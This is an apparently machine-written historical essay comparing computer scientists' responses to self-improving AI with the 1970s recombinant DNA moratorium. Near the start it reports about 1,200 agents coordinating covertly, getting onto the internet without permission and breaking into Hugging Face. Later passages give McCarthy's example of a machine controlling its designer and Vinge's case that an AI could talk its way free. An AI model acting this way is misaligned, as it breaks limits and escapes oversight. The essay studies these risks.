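# How computer scientists and roboticists have responded to the prospect of self-improving AI

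## What self-improving AI means, and the 1975 model of scientific restraint

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human input. Since the 1950s some computer scientists have warned that machines might become able to do this and that humans might lose control of them. For decades most of their colleagues in computing and robotics thought the prospect too remote to act on. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and some leaders of those companies were calling for a slowdown.

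People who want AI researchers to do more about the dangers of their work often point to the molecular biologists who, in 1974, halted some of their own experiments that they thought might be dangerous. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what AI researchers fear and what the biologists gave up.

### Autonomy, self-improvement and loss of control

Machine autonomy means that a machine acts without a person directing each step. A robot vacuum cleaner and a weapon that picks its own target are both autonomous, but neither improves itself by designing a better machine. Autonomy and self-improvement raise different worries, and AI researchers have sometimes studied them separately. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports on a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field.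 One subgroup considered legal liability and high-stakes decisions by autonomous systems, such as medical treatment and weapons targeting, while another considered the prospect of computers designing more intelligent computers.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including coding, running experiments and choosing what to try next. It comes in degrees, and definitions vary widely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They gave them a loose definition, under which a system need only "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. They had adapted it from a stricter one, which requires a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The interviewees mostly expected gradual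 progress from the first to the second, in which AI would speed up human researchers, then handle whole sub-tasks under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles alone. Automated research becomes recursive self-improvement in the full sense only at that last stage.

Self-improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Field and colleagues read their interviewees a more demanding definition, which adds that past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention. Under Chan and Winter's definition, an explosion could happen while people are still working in the laboratory.

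Automation does not guarantee an explosion in either sense. If a company replaces its researchers with software and gets ten times the labour, but good ideas become twenty times harder to find, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues list three further obstacles: limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take time no matter how clever the researcher is.

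Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. It can happen without self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Although the agents were not designing successors, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Self-improvement would make such failures harder to catch, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the skill to do so. A system with unintended goals could also pass those goals on to its successor.

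### What restraint costs, and how urgency differs from it

A scientific community that hears a warning about its own work can respond in several ways. In rough order of what they cost the community, they are:

1. Dismissal, which costs nothing. Researchers call the danger remote and carry on.
2. A research agenda, which costs some time and may bring in grants.
3. A code of conduct, whose price depends on whether anyone enforces it.
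4. A public warning, which puts the field's reputation and funding at risk and invites outsiders to step in.
5. A moratorium, meaning an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research. Scientists who join one give up work they want to do, and may lose a discovery to somebody who doesn't stop.
6. A request for binding law, which hands control of the rules to others. Scientists can end their own moratorium, but they cannot repeal a statute.

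The further down this list a community goes, the more restraint it shows, though the order is not strict. A code that takes grants away from violators constrains researchers more than an open letter does, and a company that asks for a law binding all its rivals may sacrifice less than one that stops alone. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) described the AI industry as facing a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

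Calling for urgent action is different from calling for restraint, though the two are easy to confuse. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that its members saw a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet they split over whether regulators should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, which are trying to automate the research. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, want policymakers to act "urgently" to see inside the companies, and propose that governments consider requiring standardised reports. Such a law would still let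 the research continue.

### The 1974 moratorium

The AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, picked the site partly for that association. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced a sudden and fast-moving development, while progress in AI had been slow enough to disappoint researchers in the field.

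The scientific restraint of 1975 concerned recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and left "sticky" ends, so a fragment from a virus or a toad could join onto a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid copies the foreign gene along with its own.

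The alarm began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium widely used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other biologists, and that autumn he told his co-workers that they should postpone putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed Pollack's call. Its author, Donald Fredrickson, directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, during the later controversy.

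Others kept working with the technique. In June 1973, at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter asked only for a committee to study the problem and recommend what to do, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call for a halt to this meeting.

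The Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, where, by Berg's recollection, the geneticist Norton Zinder said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people to leave these experiments alone. They did. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in the journal *Science* of 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

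- Type 1 was the building of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA able to copy itself. Bacteria might then spread the viral genes among people and other species.

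The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. All other work could continue, though the letter asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to plasmids. It also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Two admissions in the letter matter for any comparison with AI. The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", as there were few experimental data. They also conceded that compliance would mean postponing, and possibly abandoning, some worthwhile science. This would affect some of their own research, since the eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen.

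Reactions varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, circulated a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on plasmids, told the journal *Nature* that he wished the statement "had been presented less pompously". Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, nonetheless recalled that the moratorium was "universally observed". He was not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

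### Asilomar, February 1975

The halt lasted seven months for most of the deferred work. The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 with about 150 people. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) lists 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers among them. The journalists had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

The meeting was contentious. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments with plasmids, and Anderson made its members concede that they had little experience of handling microbes that cause epidemics. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without restrictions of that kind. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made more progress by championing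 biological containment, the use of bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some of the virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer carrier on paper by morning.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. So they limited their own work partly to prevent others from limiting it.

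The organisers drafted a statement overnight. On the last morning Brenner forced a vote on its central claim, that the pause was over and work should go on with safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. Shortly before the noon deadline Berg called for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter that started the moratorium.

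The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sets out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
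|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, where neither causes disease |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria and carriers | Cloning random fragments of DNA from mammals |
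| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested carriers | Extending antibiotic resistance in the more virulent human pathogens |
| Too serious for existing containment | Deferral | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins |

Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed starting with strict precautions, then tightening or loosening them at annual workshops as evidence came in. They also wanted research on unknowns, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

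The statement dealt almost entirely with accidents. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the meeting an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Critics later complained that the meeting had ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg answered that those possibilities lay far in the future, whereas researchers were already planning the experiments in dispute.

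### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH had created its advisory committee in October 1974, as requested in the letter. The committee met the day after Asilomar closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Permanent rules took another sixteen months. Many people wrote in about an early draft, most of them to complain that it was too lax, and in December 1975 the committee went through three rival versions line by line. A public meeting followed in February.

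NIH (1976) released the guidelines on 23 June and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines gave every permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that they did so because each kind of barrier guards against failure in the other. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security facility. The biological levels for *E. coli* ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain, to EK3. At the middle level, EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required tests in animals to confirm this. The guidelines prohibited six classes of experiment, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

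The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, and the penalty for ignoring them was the loss of NIH money, a serious threat in a field where NIH paid for the vast majority of projects. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to laws because he could revise them quickly. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Berg later counted avoiding restrictive legislation among the successes of the affair. The biologists had accepted a moratorium and then guidelines enforced through funding, but they had not asked for binding law, and many dreaded it.

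In January 1979, a revised version of the rules eased the containment requirements for work with *E. coli*, after such experiments had produced no harmful effects.

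## Early warnings in computing and how colleagues answered them, 1951 to 2007

The biologists took five years to get from Robert Pollack's telephone call to guidelines tied to funding. In computing, the warnings began two decades before that call, and by 2007 the field still had no common position on them. The warnings came from people who were hard to ignore, and colleagues did reply, though usually individually and sometimes angrily.

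### Turing, Wiener and the checkers program

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) that engineers could build machines that learn from experience. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he added that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control eventually. He gave the paper as a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester on which a panel of academics discussed each guest's ideas. He asked nothing of researchers, and he expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

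Good (1962) recalled that most scientists of the time did not think intelligent machinery was feasible. Speakers at computing symposia often said that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, tried to refute that answer. Wiener (1960) drew much of his evidence from checkers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that such machines were already no longer completely under their makers' control.

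Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. It acts faster than they can follow, so their criticism may come too late. It also pursues the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from what they intended. If a bottle factory runs a program that maximises output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production. A machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games with badly chosen scoring rules might win by those rules and destroy the country. If people cannot step in quickly enough, Wiener wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire". He said little about self-improvement in the sense of machines designing machines, but he did discuss machines that revise their own strategies and saw no foreseeable limit to this.

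Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. To think otherwise, he said, was to believe in magic or to hold that the human will is an illusion.

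This does not answer the bottle factory example, in which a machine that also has no will ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. Samuel's own program also fit poorly with his claim that a machine can put out only what someone has put in. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that the program had helped discredit the cruder versions of that doctrine, because it played far better than Samuel did.

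Samuel never changed his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In the same comments he predicted that computers would soon take over many tasks that people had thought were theirs alone, but he thought that critics were blaming the computer for human failings.

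Wiener wanted scientists to show foresight and candour. He had considered suppressing the new science but decided against it. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described the moral position of its founders as uncomfortable and argued that holding back would only leave the work to the most irresponsible engineers. He chose publicity instead, which his autobiography treats as an ethical duty, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). He ended his 1960 article by asking scientists to imagine where their new powers may lead and to stop assuming that faster is always better. In 1947 he had publicly refused to help with guided missiles, but he was protesting against military use and never proposed that his colleagues stop building learning machines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview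 with U.S. News & World Report near the end of his life, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, first described an "explosion" in a report on early neural networks, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

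The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Most writers now say superintelligence.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
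3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, then it should be able to design something better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in turn, and so on. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

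Good left the second half of step 3 and the repetition in step 4 implicit. The definition and step 2 are hard to dispute. The argument depends most on step 4, which assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design. The gains would taper off if good ideas became harder to find too quickly. Good did not defend this assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers made it explicit in 2010, in the most careful restatement of the argument, and researchers still disagree about it.

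B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good answered that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion, and that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it before 2000.

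The docility condition in step 5 covers most of what people now call AI safety. It is circular, because the machine is supposed to tell us how to control it but must already be under enough control to tell us honestly. Good complained that people seldom raised this condition outside science fiction, but he did not develop it himself.

He also did not ask anyone to slow down. The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, but nothing came of it. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good said in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

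### The Serbelloni meeting of 1972

Good's paper reached AI researchers through his friend Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and put it on the reading list for a meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Ten men attended, nearly all from AI research or the computer industry. The meeting was a rare attempt by AI researchers to reach a shared view of the dangers of their work, and it took place two years before Berg's committee met for its one day at MIT. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*.

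The group's list of risks included losing control of systems too complex to understand, handing tools to "political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The members discussed auditing computer programs and developing programs that could understand other programs. The conclusion they then signed committed nobody to any action. It stated that social consequences were becoming more important, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

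John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued for waiting. He had told Michie beforehand that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. He also thought it might be dangerous to build a system that improved itself in ways people did not understand. For instance, a machine trained to make its designer press a reward button might control the designer because that was easier than pleasing him. McCarthy went further here than Good had in describing how control might fail. But he judged existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous. Human-level AI might take five years or five hundred, and he expected that by the time researchers knew how to build it, they would know far more about its consequences and could even ask the machine which policy to adopt.

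Powell calls the claim that it was "too early" disingenuous, since the people who made it were happy to speculate about benefits. She also points to concerns about funding. Michie had first proposed a meeting on the "social responsibility" of researchers, devoted to threats. By the time it took place, he knew that a report for the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving funds away from Michie's kind of robotics. The title had changed to "social implications", and the agenda had grown to include benefits. The funding explanation fits Michie well but McCarthy less well, because McCarthy's view about timing did not depend on a grant.

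Michie's poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, taken the same year, suggests that views like McCarthy's were common. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial" and a few "overwhelming". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that respondents were roughly divided between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that. So many of these scientists took the danger seriously, but most expected it at or after the end of their careers. Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

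### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was a harsher critic. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is about the immorality of giving computers work that only humans should do, according to *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). The book has little to do with runaway machines, but Weizenbaum also claimed that nobody ought to do certain kinds of research, which Turing, Wiener and Good had not claimed.

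Weizenbaum proposed two tests for rejecting research, in an article quoted by the education technologist Stephen Downes. Researchers should reject a project if the mere thought of it ought to disgust every civilised person, as with a proposal to couple an animal's brain and visual system to computers. They should also reject work that can easily be seen to have irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it much easier for governments to listen in on conversations.

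Downes accepts the case for moral limits on science but finds Weizenbaum's tests weak, and that judgment seems right. People differ about what disgusts them, and almost any important technology has irreversible effects that nobody foresaw. Strictly applied, the second test would have ruled out the telephone. The tests also lacked the short list of experiments and the condition for resuming them that made the 1974 letter workable.

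In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He wrote that the idea that some research should not be done frightened him, and that Weizenbaum's notion of "obscene" work was so vague that activist bureaucrats could make it mean whatever they liked. He also wrote that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind the book, a claim Weizenbaum called "bizarre and absurd". Michie, despite his interest in the risks, wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Benjamin Kuipers, a young researcher at MIT, was less hostile and thought that shrill accusations had obscured some important concerns. Buchanan welcomed the challenge to sharpen one's moral criteria.

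McCarthy's fear of bureaucrats resembles the biologists' fear of the secretary of labor at Asilomar a year earlier. The biologists responded by writing their own rules. The AI researchers saw no need to, since Weizenbaum had appealed to individual conscience, with no committee or deadline. The quarrel became personal and stayed that way. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy declined to go over the book again because he had already commented on such views "at more than sufficient length".

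### Vinge, and Joy's call to relinquish research

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point the singularity because old ways of forecasting would stop working there.

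Vinge complained that Good had foreseen runaway self-improvement but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not think anyone could keep it locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. He thought laws against building it would fail too, because its economic and military advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first.

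This left researchers with little to do except choose the route. Vinge urged them to work on amplifying human intelligence through closer teams of people and computers, so that humans might take part in whatever came next. In the same paper, he described a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than a brain, but they argued about how much computing power this would take. Most thought that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. The scientists in Michie's poll had likewise accepted the possibility but disagreed about the date.

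Bill Joy asked for research to stop. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written some of the most widely used software of his time. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, might copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large factories. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough to build intelligent robots that could copy themselves.

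Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the renunciation of biological weapons, first by the United States alone and then by treaty. He said scientists and engineers would need to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and blow the whistle on violators. Countries would need to check that others had stopped, which he admitted would be difficult when the same knowledge had so many commercial uses.

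Joy proposed giving up more than Berg and his fellow biologists did in 1974. They temporarily put off a narrow set of experiments, while he wanted to close off parts of whole fields indefinitely. But the biologists were giving up their own experiments, whereas Joy carried on with his work on software, though he wrote that he could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists" they accused him of tunnel vision. They argued that he had projected three technologies forward as if nobody would react to them, when in practice society and technology continually shape each other. Protests, they noted, had already thrown the makers of genetically modified food into disarray. They wrote that nanotechnology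 hardly existed outside designs on paper and that thinking robots that reproduced themselves were a distant prospect, so people would have many chances to change course before the future Joy feared arrived.

That was a good description of genetic engineering, where the 1976 guidelines had been one of the reactions Joy left out. But it depends on the technology moving slowly enough for institutions to notice and respond. Good and Vinge had claimed that machine intelligence would at some point advance too fast for that. Brown and Duguid treated this prospect as too remote to plan for, as did most people who worked on AI in 2000, but they did not refute the claim.

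### Why no collective position emerged

The record of AI research gave people good reason to discount the warnings. Good's machine had not been built by 2000. Wiener's friends had told him in 1959 that a computer would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and they were right, since a program called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. But this mattered less than people had expected, because Belle could only play chess. The first generation of AI researchers had believed that great chess required the core of human intelligence, according to a history quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*.

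Other projects failed outright. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" in machine translation. British funding shrank after the Lighthill report, and American funding and investment fell in the late 1980s, when expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) disappointed their buyers. Researchers embarrassed by their field's promises had little interest in talk of superhuman machines, even as a warning.

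They also had no particular work to stop, so even a researcher who believed everything in Good's paper would have struggled to write a useful moratorium. In 1974 biologists could name the plasmids they would not build, because several laboratories were about to build them. No AI researcher between 1951 and 2007 could point to an experiment and say with any confidence that postponing it would prevent an intelligence explosion. McCarthy came closest, because he worried about self-improving systems that nobody understood, but he thought the existing ones were harmless.

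The subject's association with fiction and popular writing did not help its reputation among academics. Magazines had long treated it as monster fiction, and *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* feature, began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein. By the 1990s, the people who wrote most about the singularity were novelists, inventors and futurists. Chalmers observed that the discussion had taken place largely on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off.

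In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took on roughly the job that Good had proposed in 1970. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten self-improving AI, but he soon came to think that it would be catastrophic by default. He asked researchers to work out how to give such a system stable and benevolent goals before anyone built it, and called this "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an idea they traced to Good.

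The institute had few ties to academic AI in its early years. It ran its own conferences, the Singularity Summits, starting at Stanford in 2006. In August 2007, Bruce Klein, who worked for the institute and an AI start-up, ran an informal survey about when AI might exceed human ability (Müller and Bostrom, 2014, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Some established figures began to take part, and the second summit, in September 2007, had talks by Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist at MIT, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook. No scientific society in the field had yet examined the prospect of self-improving AI. AAAI did so in 2008, and most of its panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming.

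## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and the president of AAAI, commissioned a panel to study the long-term effects of AI on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

In their announcement, Horvitz and Selman cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. They wanted the members to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people could lose control of such machines. They also asked whether research guidelines would be worth having. The panel had a precedent in the guidelines that the biologists produced after their own meeting at Asilomar.

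### The members and their meeting

The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs, and most were professors. Sebastian Thrun had led the team behind Stanley, a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago had strongly influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the members, called them "reasonable AI folks" in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009).

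The panel had no members from the Singularity Institute. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the field of machine ethics (the design of machines that take moral considerations into account) had been at the meeting. They had written a book on the subject and so were not neutral, but the omission was odd for a panel with a subgroup on ethics.

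The members discussed their subjects by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members. Two members not pictured, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz had intended a "largely field-internal reflection".

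On 15 July the chairs and six members presented highlights of the panel's work at the field's main international conference, in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) shows that the session lasted an hour. In August the chairs published an interim report of about 1,500 words, and most of what outsiders know about the panel's conclusions comes from it.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

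McAllester led the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. According to Horvitz and Selman's interim report, its members started from popular hopes and fears, which ranged from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a technological singularity to novels and films about robots that escape human control. The subgroup thought that the public, futurists and science fiction writers focused on such outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI.

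They also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

This combines claims that need separate answers. Someone could think an intelligence explosion impossible and still worry about losing control, since the machine in Wiener's bottle factory example is no cleverer than its owner. Someone else could expect an explosion and think that people would stay in charge. Horvitz and Selman gave a single verdict on all these claims, so readers cannot tell which positions the panel members considered and rejected.

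The members did agree on the need for more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". To verify a program, an engineer specifies what it may and may not do, then tries to prove that it will always stay within those limits. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel had looked at methods resembling formal versions of the Laws of Robotics, the rules that restrain the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought researchers could draw on theorem proving and decision theory, and he wondered whether a system could detect when it had too little information to act and then ask a person for help.

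This kind of proof is hard to get for a machine that works among people, because its designers cannot list every situation it will meet. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, slides summarising the panel's findings, Grosz (2015) called it much harder than for closed systems. Even a successful proof would leave part of Wiener's worry unaddressed, because it can show that a machine does what its makers specified but not that they specified what they wanted, which was the problem for the owner of the bottle factory.

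Some members, though apparently not most, wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. They expected technical work to then show how likely each variant was and what risks it carried. These members evidently thought the idea was still too vague to assess. Their request was sensible, but it is in tension with the panel's general scepticism, because people can reasonably doubt a vague prediction without being able to say with much precision how unlikely it is.

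The subgroup nevertheless suggested telling people and organisations outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also wanted scientists to share the reasons for their "overall comfort", to educate the public about the benefits of AI, and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

McAllester was less comfortable. In July 2009 Fortnow reported a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers, and he thought the public would notice it when automated help systems became useful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", his name for recursive self-improvement.

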